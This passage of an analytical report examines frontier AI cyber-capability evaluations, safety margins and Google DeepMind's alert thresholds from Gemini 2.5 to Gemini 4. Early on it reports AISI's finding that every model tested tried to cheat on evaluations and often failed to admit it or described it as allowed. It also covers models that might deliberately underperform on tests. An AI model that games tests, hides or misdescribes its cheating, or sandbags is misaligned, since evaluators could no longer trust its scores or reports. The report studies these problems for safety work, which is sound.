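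A rule that gives credit for one success in many attempts magnifies those small rates. If each attempt has a 0.3 percent chance of succeeding through a shortcut, 75 attempts have a 20 percent chance of producing at least one false success. With only 12 hard challenges, each challenge wrongly credited adds eight percentage points to the score. These figures are only illustrative, because shortcuts cluster in particular challenges and solutions to Google DeepMind's challenges are harder to look up. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind chose challenges that its supplier had never published. This guards against posted solutions, but a model could still find an answer left in a file.

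The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI examined tried to get around the rules, GPT-5.4 in about 14 percent of its runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable way to detect cheating, because they often failed to admit what they had done or described it as allowed. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for its published results, and to its knowledge those results contain no successful cheating. It warns that testers may not have time for this review if developers release models faster.

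Test designers can close known loopholes, and *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post by ddkang, reports that success rates fell after the benchmark's developers did so. Google DeepMind instead counted the two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro solved through shortcuts. Without them, the score would have been 9 of 12, with an interval from 43 to 95 percent. Counting them was reasonable for a warning, since the experts thought the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier.

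Faulty tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, and a simple count would have recorded this as the model's failure. Mythos Preview's first failure on Cooling Tower is also easy to misread, because the range tests attacks on industrial control systems but the model got stuck in the ordinary office network. The result is therefore little evidence of its skill with industrial systems. Google DeepMind checks samples of its transcripts for 12 kinds of fault, including error messages from the test environment. These checks matter most when a model scores zero, because a few broken challenges could be the only ones it would otherwise have solved.

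### Ranges without defenders

Most cyber ranges are easier than real networks, which inflates scores. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside.

Success on undefended ranges is limited evidence that a model has reached a threshold. Meta's first cyber threshold, as listed by the Frontier Model Forum, requires a complete break-in at a company-sized network that follows best security practice. A model could finish every undefended range and still fall well short of that.

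*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tries to measure how much active defenders change an attacker's results. The team first ran an AI attacker on static ranges, some of military grade, with more than 20 machines. The attacker took over the whole network in every scenario, with success rates from 41 to 100 percent. The team then added AI agents that monitored the network, strengthened it and responded to the intruder, and compared the results with and without them.

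Because attackers and defenders both improve as models do, this kind of range should take longer to saturate. But if testers upgrade the defender for each new attacker, the success rate may stay flat while attackers become much more dangerous to ordinary companies, which won't all have the latest defender. A developer that wants to know how close a model is to a threshold should therefore also test each new model against the same fixed defender.

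AISI's result on Zero Energy weakens the argument that range scores mostly reflect missing defences. The range has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately build in an attack path, yet two models solved it in every completed run. Both models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the result shows their capability rather than what an ordinary customer would get from them.

Real networks can also be easier to attack than cyber ranges. A large company has thousands of machines and employees, any of which may be a weak point, and a human attacker can step in when the model gets stuck. Tests on real systems avoid some of this guesswork. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to look for unknown flaws in the government's own public code. It warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to finding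 and fixing real vulnerabilities.

### From a test score to real harm

Even a perfectly accurate score has to be converted into an estimate of harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most cyber thresholds are variations on two capabilities: helping unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without human help. A test of whole, unaided attacks measures the second directly, but it can miss a model's ability to help unskilled people, who can use it for the hardest steps and do the rest themselves.

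Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attacks. For example, finding an unknown vulnerability can take an expert months, which keeps many people from trying. They propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, as economists track the price of a basket of goods.

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to develop an exploit. A model that cuts that development cost by three-quarters reduces the total to $55,000. An attacker with a fixed budget could then carry out about 1.8 times as many attacks, although the model could not complete one by itself. If the model instead halved the cost of a $2,000 stage, it might score just as well on a challenge that tests that stage, but the total would fall by only $1,000.

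The number of challenges a model solves is a poor measure of danger unless testers know which skills require a lot of resources from attackers. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of 50 challenges. Its success rate was 40 percent in operational security but only about 6 percent in exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that models of the time mainly helped attackers work faster and do more, without giving them fundamentally new abilities.

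This makes a score of 0 of 13 on complete attacks weaker evidence than it first appears. Google DeepMind wrote that these results confirmed that Gemini 3 Pro was below the cyber CCL, yet it defines that CCL by how much a model helps attackers. It also wrote that AI would make sophisticated attacks cheaper by fully or partially automating key skills, and the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in those skills. The failed attacks alone therefore can't show that the model was below the CCL. The conclusion may still be right, since solving a challenge once in 75 attempts is far from automating it, and a person would still have to link the stages together.

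A more direct test would give some people the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they carry out parts of an attack. The Gemini 3 Pro report draws on a randomised trial of this kind for biological risks but describes none for cyber.

### Models that recognise tests

A model could also score low because it recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra attempts wouldn't correct this error. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk area, and staff read transcripts from some of the tests outside cyber. The company found clear signs that the model knew it was in an artificial environment, but no sandbagging. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic checked Claude 4 Opus for sandbagging too. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon addresses it under chemical, biological,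 radiological and nuclear risks. These checks are useful but can't exclude sandbagging that leaves no trace in a transcript.

### How developers allow for error

Google DeepMind allows for measurement error mainly through the second margin in its CCL decisions, which leads to "cannot rule out" findings. A developer could apply such a rule to sampling error by comparing the threshold with the top of the confidence interval. Suppose experts decided that a model would be at the CCL if it could solve 20 percent of the v2 challenges, and others like them. A score of 0 of 13 has an upper bound of 25 percent, so this test alone could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. A score of 0 of 17 would bring the bound just below 20 percent. The confidence interval does not account for the absence of defenders in the tests or for partial help to attackers, so experts would still have to allow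 for those separately.

The Gemini 3 Pro report gives no figure for its allowance, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence must be for Google DeepMind to rule out a CCL. But the company has applied the rule to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where it initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL. Later analysis found that the model had not.

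External testing is a second safeguard. Outside groups tested Gemini 3 Pro with their own methods and found that it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but still struggled with hard ones. Google DeepMind judged this consistent with its own results. This agreement is good evidence against mistakes in one company's challenges or scaffold, but weaker for ruling out faults that the tests share, such as the absence of defenders. The outside groups also tested an earlier version of the model, which Google DeepMind considered similar to the final one.

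Developers and institutes also replace tests when they become too easy for models. Google DeepMind's v2 challenges are harder than the first set and extend its testing to all seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues identified, including phishing, malware and denial of service. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI said it would move to ranges with stronger security, monitoring and real-time response.

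A harder set of tasks is most useful if current models can solve part of it. Testers can then run several models on both the old and new sets and estimate how scores on one correspond to scores on the other. If every current model scores zero on the new set, testers know only that it is harder, and the first model to solve any of it may solve most of it.

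## How large a margin must be and what it costs

Later elicitation, measurement error and growth between evaluation rounds each multiply the measured ability, so a developer can estimate the margin it needs by multiplying its allowances for all three. The calculation below is an illustration with round numbers, not taken from any developer's framework.

### A worked example

Suppose the capability threshold is a 50 percent time horizon of 40 hours on hacking tasks. METR uses this figure for the higher of two cyber tiers in the November 2025 version of its example framework. The developer makes five assumptions:

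- Time horizons for hacking double every 5 months.
- Users will eventually get twice the time horizon that the testers got.
- The true time horizon may be 1.5 times the measured one.
- A full evaluation round takes place every 3 months.
- Safeguards take 3 months to prepare.

A released model no longer improves through training, so its margin must cover only elicitation and error. That margin is 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the developer can release the model without strong safeguards if it measures below 40 ÷ 3, or about 13.3 hours.

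If a successor is built before the next round, the margin must also cover three months of growth, a factor of 2^(3/5), or about 1.5. This raises the margin to about 4.5 and puts the warning level at 8.8 hours.

The margin needs to include time to prepare safeguards only if the developer will not delay a release. In the worst case, a model measures just under the warning level and the developer does nothing for three months. The next round of testing sets off the alert, and the safeguards take three more months to prepare. If the developer keeps releasing better models in the meantime, the margin has to cover six months of growth, a factor of about 2.3. The full margin is then about 6.9, which puts the warning level at 5.8 hours.

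As a formula:

margin = elicitation gain × error factor × 2^((interval + preparation time) ÷ doubling time)

Shah and colleagues note that developers sometimes state a buffer in months instead. The parts of the buffer can then be added together. With a doubling time of 5 months, an elicitation gain of 2 equals 5 months of progress, and an error factor of 1.5 equals 2.9 months. Adding 3 months for the interval between tests and 3 for preparation gives 13.9 months. More frequent testing would not reduce the elicitation and error parts, which make up more than half of the total.

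The sixfold buffer in effective compute that Google and Anthropic once planned falls between the two larger margins. If effective compute grew sixfold a year, the buffer would equal 12 months of progress, or a factor of 5.3 in time horizon. That would be enough only for a developer willing to delay a release.

None of these margins comes with a probability. If the factor of 2 for elicitation is the developer's best guess, users will exceed it about half the time. If 2 and 1.5 are both cautious upper limits, their product is more cautious than either, because both are unlikely to be reached at once. A developer that published its inputs would need to say whether they were best guesses or upper limits. Stelling and colleagues gave Google's framework 25 percent for its explanation of how its assessments account for improvements made after training, and suggested that it describe any forecasts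 showing that the buffer is wide enough.

### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time, each by a factor of two in the unfavourable direction.

| Change | Released model | Successor, if the developer will delay a release | Successor, if it will not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Doubling time of 2.5 months, not 5 | 3 | 6.9 | 15.8 |
| Elicitation gain of 4, not 2 | 6 | 9.1 | 13.8 |
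| Error factor of 3, not 1.5 | 6 | 9.1 | 13.8 |
| Interval of 6 months, not 3 | 3 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| Preparation time of 6 months, not 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 10.4 |

The pace of progress has the largest effect on the widest margin because it compounds over all six months. If cyber progress sped up as much as METR estimated for Anthropic's models in general, the doubling time would be roughly 2.5 months. A warning level of 5.8 hours would then be far too high. A model that measured just under it could have a successor at about 31 hours six months later, or 92 hours with the allowances for elicitation and error, which is more than twice the threshold.

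The evidence supports some of these changes more than others, though. Published doubling times for cyber range from 9.8 months down to 4.7, and even halving the shortest would give a margin of about 18. For a developer that tests with small token budgets, elicitation is more uncertain than the pace of progress. AISI estimated that a larger token budget could lengthen the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, and an elicitation gain of 7 would raise the margin to 24. A developer that already tests with large budgets can assume a much smaller gain, and the pace of progress is its bigger concern.

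An error factor of 1.5 looks too small for a model near the limit of what a test can measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the 50 percent time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 3.4 times the estimate, and using 3.4 as the error factor raises the margins in the example to 6.8, 10.3 and 15.6. METR's estimate covers general tasks, not hacking, but a developer with a similar cyber result could not rule out that the model had reached 40 hours.

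AISI's narrow cyber tasks take an expert 12 hours at most, which is a practical argument for a wide margin. The tasks could plausibly show that a model had reached 5.8 or 8.8 hours, but could not easily show that it had reached 13.3.

### What has to be ready when the alert sounds

The preparation time is the least well supported number in the example. It covers several kinds of work, only some of which a developer can finish long before it has the dangerous model.

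Misuse classifiers are programs that screen requests and answers for signs of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds. Prompting an existing language model to act as the classifier is quick to set up but expensive to run on many requests. A custom-trained classifier takes longer to build but is cheaper to run. Linear probes, which detect warning signs in the model's internal activations, are cheaper still, but they typically need retraining for every model version. So a developer can write its rules and collect training examples as soon as a model reaches the alert threshold. But however wide the margin is, the developer can't fit the probes or test the whole system as users will get it until the new model exists.

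Account checks establish who is using the model. In METR's example, users must prove their identity to get advanced hacking help, and the developer may send everyone else's requests to a weaker model. A trusted access programme gives vetted defenders capabilities that the developer blocks for the public. The time needed to prepare such a programme depends on demand. If each application takes an hour to check, ten full-time reviewers would need 25 weeks to get through 10,000. The Frontier Model Forum warns that manual vetting is hard to scale, that applicants can fabricate credentials, and that people with legitimate access may misuse it or change employers.

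The weights need protection as soon as they exist, since a thief can remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. For a model at the cyber CCL, Google recommends Security Level 2+. This builds on the second level of a scheme by RAND, a US research organisation, adding measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to defend against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. METR's example requires RAND's level 3 for its eight-hour cyber tier and level 4, meant to defend against sophisticated state attackers, for its 40-hour tier.

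Google says it stops at 2+ because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model, so the benefit of stricter security would not justify slowing innovation. That is debatable, because defenders need time to adapt and may have none after a theft. But the lower standard makes preparation easier, particularly if Google's existing security already meets it. A smaller company with weaker security might need far longer than three months to hire and vet security staff.

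METR also moved its deadline for this work earlier. The August 2025 version of its example required the security to be in place before the developer built a model that reached the tier, while the November version requires it before development of that model begins. The developer then has to forecast whether the finished model will reach the tier, so the warning has to come from the previous model.

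Developers have published little about how long any of this takes, and the Frontier Model Forum gives no durations. OpenAI's work to secure Astra was still unfinished after 11 days, which gives one lower bound for internal security. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, another example policy, gives a developer four weeks from the start of an evaluation to confirm that its security is adequate. A developer that misses this deadline must halt further frontier development, but the deadline isn't evidence of how long the work takes.

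Testing the safeguards can also take weeks. For biological and chemical weapons, METR asks in its example framework for thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. Twenty full-time testers would need about four weeks to complete 3,000 hours, and fixing the problems they found would take more time. For cyber, METR asks only for "best-effort" refusals and filters.

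Much of this work can run in parallel, so preparation takes as long as the slowest chain of tasks. Three months is a reasonable guess, and the margin is not very sensitive to errors in it. Each extra month of preparation widens the margin by 15 percent if the doubling time is 5 months, or by 32 percent if it is 2.5 months.

### What a premature alert costs

A margin of 6.9 gives a very early warning if models turn out to need none of the allowance for elicitation and error. The developer's best model would then take 13.9 months to go from the warning level to the threshold. If the developer released a new version every two months, about seven versions would set off the alert before one reached the threshold. After several reassuring reviews, staff may start to treat the next one as a formality, even though it could be the review of a model that has reached the threshold.

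Safeguards that come too early also hurt defenders, who ask for much the same help as attackers. Someone who wants to know whether a flaw in their company's software is exploitable may need a working exploit to find out. Suppose one in every 1,000 security requests comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 95 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and 1,998 legitimate ones. These rates are invented, and the Frontier Model Forum gives no real ones, but the imbalance will arise wherever attackers are rare and their requests look like legitimate ones.

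Trusted access gives some of that help back to defenders, but unevenly. The Frontier Model Forum points out that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements. A hospital with one IT technician may need the help more than a bank with a security department, but is less likely to pass the vetting.

If attackers can get the same help from rivals' models, restricting one model inconveniences its legitimate users and protects few victims. This is marginal-risk reasoning, in which a developer counts only the danger that its own release adds. Google takes this into account when it judges a release, and it may also accept weaker protection for the model's weights if comparable public models have weaker protection.

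AISI put the lag between closed and open-weight models at four to eight months. If a developer applied full safeguards to the first model to cross the 5.8-hour warning level, people could download an equally capable open-weight model four to eight months later, when the developer's newest models might still be six to ten months short of the threshold.

Marginal-risk reasoning has a serious weakness when several companies use it, because each can justify weak safeguards by pointing to another's. If two companies do this, neither release adds much danger given the other, but attackers can use either model, and a company that tightens its safeguards alone achieves little. Google acknowledges part of this problem, writing that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

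The comparison between models is also uncertain. If each company's measured time horizon could be off by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the ratio between them could be off by a factor of about 1.8, so a rival's model that looks equally capable may be well behind. The rival may also add safeguards or withdraw its model next month, which would leave the unprotected model as the attackers' best option.

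The argument is much stronger when the equally capable model has open weights, since nobody can withdraw it. METR's example framework applies this distinction to theft by requiring strong protection of a model's weights unless the model is less capable than one anyone can download.

### Weighing early alerts against late ones

If the alert comes late, a model above the threshold may be in public use for months without adequate safeguards. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, disrupting its customers, or keep it available while building the safeguards. Neither option recovers stolen weights or exploits that attackers have already built. By contrast, the developer can lift a needless restriction, although defenders may have missed some flaws while it was in place.

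A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let p be the probability that a model has reached the threshold, C the cost of applying safeguards to a model that has not, and L the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has. Applying them is worthwhile when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If the harm (L) is 20 times the cost (C), the developer should act once p exceeds about 5 percent. If rivals' models already offer most of the same help, so that safeguards would prevent only a tenth of that harm, p has to exceed 33 percent. Nobody has good estimates of L or C for cyber, but the rule helps show where people disagree. Two people who interpret the test results the same way may still want different margins if they disagree about how much rivals' models matter.

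Most of the drawbacks of a wide margin come from restricting users, so a developer can avoid them at the lower alert levels by choosing responses that don't restrict anyone. In the worked example, staff could start building classifiers and vetting applicants for trusted access when a model measures 5.8 hours. At 8.8 hours, the developer would fully assess every update before release. It would switch the safeguards on only at 13.3 hours. The two lower levels would take staff time and money, but they would not cause the model to refuse defenders' requests.

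### Testing continuously, building early or holding the release

More frequent testing reduces growth between rounds, so a developer could try to test almost continuously. If it ran full tests every two weeks, the margin for a successor would fall from 4.5 to 3.2. It can't fall below 3, because the factors for elicitation and error remain. In practice, frequent tests have to be light and automated, which probably makes them less accurate. If they raised the error factor from 1.5 to 2, the margin would be 4.3, nearly as large as the original 4.5.

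METR's example framework makes light tests more targeted. The developer runs them at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for significant internal operations. The added tests cover points where the model's practical ability may jump without a large increase in compute.

A developer can also build safeguards by default. OpenAI did something like this when it planned for each new model as though it could reach High. If the classifiers and account checks already exist, preparation time falls to nearly zero, and the developer no longer needs to widen the margin from 4.5 to 6.9. If the developer also switches them on by default, an unnoticed crossing is less dangerous, but the safeguards then hinder defenders all the time. Default safeguards can also become outdated, because filters that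 stop an amateur from misusing today's model may not stop a skilled attacker from misusing a much stronger one. The developer therefore still needs to know how close its models are to the next threshold.

If a developer holds a release while it prepares, the margin doesn't have to cover preparation time, but the release is delayed, by three months in the example. Google's internal review of a model at the CCL can have this effect. The delay hurts the developer and its customers, and it hurts more when competitors are releasing, which makes the promise to hold a release hardest to keep when it is most needed. Holding also leaves the model on the company's servers, where someone could steal it. Google's conditions on safeguards against misuse apply only to external release, not to internal use or further development. A developer that relies on holding therefore has to secure the weights first.

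### What outside guidance asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to judge risks with a safety margin that allows for later capability gains, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail, and to give the EU's AI Office details of the margin before releasing a model. The chapter sets no minimum size for the margin. The Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

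The Frontier Model Forum is no more specific about how large the margin should be. Its 2026 report notes that several companies use tiers that trigger action well before risk becomes intolerable, and it treats the amount of evidence needed to decide that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question. The Forum's advice to weigh several kinds of evidence together is sensible but makes a numerical margin harder to define, because there is no single score from which to measure the distance to the threshold.

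METR's example policies are more concrete, though METR doesn't present them as recommendations for leading developers. Its policy for developers behind the frontier has stages, and the first checks take little effort. A model stays in the early stage while it scores below the leading models of early 2024 on ordinary benchmarks, such as programming and mathematics, and well below experts and those models on simple tests of dangerous skills. For cyber, the suggested tests include Cybench. Once a model fails either condition, the developer starts running full evaluations at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Leading developers passed that first stage long ago, but a developer can still use a simple test with a wide margin to decide when to start a more demanding test with a narrower one.

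Before training a larger model, the developer also has to convince an outside reviewer that the increase in scale will not take the model past a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A margin can do the most good when applied before training, but this approach depends heavily on forecasts.

Under METR's example framework, the developer also forecasts when it will reach the next tier, giving dates for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A cautious developer would have its safeguards ready by the 10th-percentile date, since it expects only a one-in-ten chance of needing them sooner. The framework's two cyber tiers, at eight and 40 hours, are also a factor of five apart. Under the worked example's assumptions, reaching the lower tier would give enough warning to a developer that is willing to delay a release and so needs a margin of 4.5, but not to one that needs a margin of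 6.9.

The policy for developers behind the frontier also has the developer publish a score below which it is confident that a model lacks the hazardous ability, along with its best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. Leading companies could easily do the same, and outsiders could then see the size of the margin and check whether it had changed.

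## Google DeepMind's cyber alert from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

In June 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. In October 2026, 16 months later, it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the CCL itself. The results in between allow a rough comparison of a real margin with the allowances in the worked example, although Google changed both its tests and the definition of the CCL during that time.

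### From single steps to whole attacks

Google DeepMind used two sets of challenges in this period, v1 and v2. Each of the 12 hard challenges in v1 tests one step of an attack, while each v2 challenge requires the model to carry out a whole simulated attack.

| Model | Results published | Cyber result | Alert threshold | Cyber CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | Early 2025 | At most 1 of 12 hard single steps | Not reached | Not reached |
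| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 6 of 12 hard single steps | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | At most 6 of 12 hard single steps | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12 hard single steps, 0 of 13 whole attacks | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, no score given | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 12 of 12 whole attacks | Reached | Could not rule out |

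The single-step score rose from near zero to nearly full marks in less than a year. Part of the first rise comes from comparing different kinds of model, because Flash models are Gemini's smaller, cheaper models. The rise from 6 to 11 is a better comparison because both models are Pro versions, though Gemini 3 Pro was also tested with better tools.

When Google announced the first alert, it wrote that a model might reach the CCL within the next few months. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends more computation on reasoning before it answers, came soon afterwards. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated August 1, 2025. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind again concluded that it was below the CCL.

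The November 2025 decision on Gemini 3 Pro relied heavily on the new whole-attack challenges. Google DeepMind called those results preliminary but also wrote that they confirmed the model was below the CCL. That is a strong conclusion to draw from preliminary results, particularly when the older test was nearly saturated and no longer useful.

Three months later, Google DeepMind ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with and without its Deep Think mode. It found that the model performed considerably worse with Deep Think once the cost of running it was taken into account. Even with a lot of computation, Deep Think showed no sign of being more capable than the ordinary version. This is compatible with AISI's finding that recent models do better with larger token budgets, because the extra computation was used differently. Deep Think reasons for longer before answering, whereas AISI let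 models take more actions, and an attacker learns a great deal from seeing what each command does. The result supports a small allowance for users who switch on Deep Think, but it provides little evidence about users who let the ordinary model run for longer.

Gemini 4 Argon then solved all 12 whole attacks, compared with five for the previous generation of Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro had solved none 11 months earlier, so either the models' ability had already improved within the Gemini 3 generation or Google DeepMind had become better at eliciting it.

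The whole-attack set had 13 challenges in 2025 and 12 in 2026. Test designers drop challenges for ordinary reasons, such as a broken environment, a leaked solution or an unintended shortcut. If Google DeepMind removed only one, the change hardly matters, because Gemini 3 Pro would still score zero and Argon would have solved at least 12 of the original 13. The comparison would be much weaker if it had rebuilt the set, because Gemini 3 Pro might have solved some of the new challenges.

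A "cannot rule out" finding doesn't establish that Argon is at the CCL. Google DeepMind reached the same finding about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, then reversed it after more analysis. But a reversal for Argon would need different evidence, because a perfect score doesn't show the upper limit of what the model can do.

The same problem affects the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced in late October 2026. If Carbon is better at hacking than Argon, the 12 whole attacks can't show by how much. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) by The Culled Criterion, a news site that uses AI assistance, Google limited the model to trusted defenders and reported a score of 88.2 percent on the security benchmark SEC-bench Pro. The public scores came from tests without safeguards, which is the right way to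 measure what a model can do but overstates what a user could do with safeguards switched on.

### How much notice the alert gave

Sixteen months is a long warning by the standards of the worked example. If time horizons double every five months, they grow about ninefold in 16 months, more than the example's widest margin, 6.9. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, it grows about elevenfold over the same period, nearly twice the buffer Google planned in 2024. These figures are only a rough guide, because Gemini models may have improved faster or slower than these general rates.

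This is a good result for a company that needs time to build safeguards. The period was at least five times as long as the three months of preparation assumed in the worked example. Google could write rules for its classifiers, collect training examples and set up an access programme for defenders long before it had a model that clearly needed them. An alert in the summer of 2026 would have left far less time, and Google would have been under more pressure to release the model anyway.

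But the alert did not work as defined. An alert threshold is supposed to flag that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment, yet Google DeepMind assessed at least three more models after Gemini 2.5 Pro and found each below the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved half of the hard single-step challenges, also had the same alert status as Gemini 3 Pro, which solved almost all of them.

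One could reply that Google said only that a crossing was possible. That is fair, and how far it rescues the alert depends on the probability Google had in mind. Suppose it had judged in June 2025 that there was a 20 percent chance of a model reaching the CCL in any three-month period. The chance of getting through five such periods without a crossing would then be:

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

If the alert meant a low chance of reaching the threshold in each three-month period, a 15-month wait would have been unsurprising. If it meant a 50 percent chance, the probability of waiting that long would be about 3 percent, and the delay would be good evidence that Google had set the alert too early. Outsiders could have told these cases apart if Google had published a probability with the alert.

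The alert gave ample notice to start preparing, but it was a poor way to track how close each new model was to the capability threshold because it was always on. After November 2025, the whole-attack challenges served that purpose instead.

A second alert threshold on those challenges, set at the first whole attack that any model completed, would have been more informative. Gemini 3 Pro would not have triggered it, but the generation that solved five would have. The alert would have come one generation before the "cannot rule out" finding, which is close to what the definition requires. It would also have given much less warning, so a company relying on it alone would have had to build its safeguards quickly. Using the early alert to begin that work and the later one to finish it would avoid most of the drawbacks of each.

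Google based the alert in force in June 2025 on an earlier definition of the cyber CCL than the one it used for its October 2026 finding. If the earlier definition would have been met sooner, the original margin was shorter than 16 months.

### The new definition of the cyber CCL

Until September 2025, a model reached Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it significantly helped with high-impact cyberattacks and so reduced their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0 of the framework, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates to September 22, 2025, replaced the cost-reduction requirement with one based on additional expected harm at severe scale. The change came three months after the first alert and two months before the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

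Google DeepMind said it made the wider revision to assess the harm a model might add in the real world, instead of focusing mainly on capability in isolation. This reasoning has some merit, because an intelligence service that already has all the money it needs may not launch many more attacks if they become ten times cheaper. Under the old wording, a model that only reduced the cost of attacks by that much would still have reached the CCL.

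The new wording can also be stricter on developers than the old one. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, which 20 criminal groups can afford, and a model reduces the cost to $300,000, which 80 groups can afford. The cost has fallen by a factor of only 3.3, well short of ten, but there could be four times as many attacks. Which wording a model meets first depends on who wants to carry out the attack and what stops them now.

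A tenfold reduction in cost is hard to achieve. Google DeepMind's study of past attacks divided each attack into seven phases. If every phase cost the same, a model that did six of them for free would reduce the total cost only sevenfold. Speeding up a single bottleneck, even a very expensive one, would not be enough.

This makes it unlikely that Gemini 3 Pro would have met the old definition. Over repeated attempts, it completed most of the hard individual steps at least once, but it never completed a whole attack. A skilled person would still have had to plan the attack, retry the failed steps and link the results, and that person's time could easily exceed a tenth of the original cost.

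The previous generation's five completed attacks are harder to judge. Suppose all 12 simulated attacks originally cost the same, and a model makes the ones it can complete almost free but gives no help with the others. Completing five attacks would then leave seven-twelfths of the total cost, which is only a 1.7-fold reduction. Completing ten would give a sixfold reduction, and 11 a twelvefold one. Under these assumptions, the first Gemini model to cross the old threshold would be Argon, which Google also could not clear under the new one.

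If a tenfold cost reduction for any one important kind of attack was enough, a model that completed five attacks might have qualified a generation earlier. Google DeepMind wrote in November 2025 that its tests were meant to estimate the average cost reduction for high-impact attacks, which favours the stricter reading that one kind was not enough. But it wrote this after the change, and a simulated attack may leave out costs that a real attacker would still have to pay.

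The old wording might have brought the finding forward by about one model generation, but probably not by a full year. This estimate rests on a simple model of costs, and someone with Google's unpublished estimates could reach a different conclusion.

More seriously, the new definition is harder to check. Google DeepMind's cyber tests still produce evidence about cost, but to decide whether a model has reached the CCL, the company's experts must now also estimate how many more attacks the lower cost would cause and how harmful they would be. For cyber, they can at least draw on a history of real attacks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Google DeepMind calls such estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little data.

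Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the updated framework. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a benchmark of biology laboratory work and showed no significant change on another about troubleshooting virology experiments. Google DeepMind explained that the new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. The alert therefore more likely stopped applying because the method changed than because the model's ability fell.

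The cyber alert, by contrast, stayed on through the same revision, which is some evidence that Google did not change the definition to remove an inconvenient warning. Another possible explanation for the long wait is that the revision raised the CCL while Google left the cyber alert roughly where it was. The distance between them would then have grown without anyone deciding that a wider margin was needed. To test this, outsiders would need to know where the alert was set before and after September 2025.

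### What Google did with the time

In June 2025, Google planned to respond to the alert by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards for Cyber Uplift Level 1. It published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, Deep Think in August, Gemini 3 Pro in November and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, which is consistent with more frequent testing. It also released the 3.5 and 3.6 models before Gemini 4. Google would have tested often anyway because it releases new models so frequently, so the dates can't show how much of the testing was a response to the alert.

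The tests also became harder, which was probably the most useful step, since Google DeepMind would soon have learned nothing new from repeating the v1 challenges. If it had waited until its models solved all of them before ordering a replacement, it would have had little basis for its decision about Gemini 3 Pro.

Google kept cyber safeguards in place throughout, although none of the models before Gemini 4 had reached the CCL. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that these safeguards substantially reduced the risk from Gemini 3 Pro. The safeguards gave some protection in case the capability finding was wrong, but less than a safety case would have given.

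The finding about Argon meant that Google needed a safety case before a general release, because a "cannot rule out" model gets the same treatment as one at the CCL. Google could also consider the record of past incidents when it judged the remaining risk.

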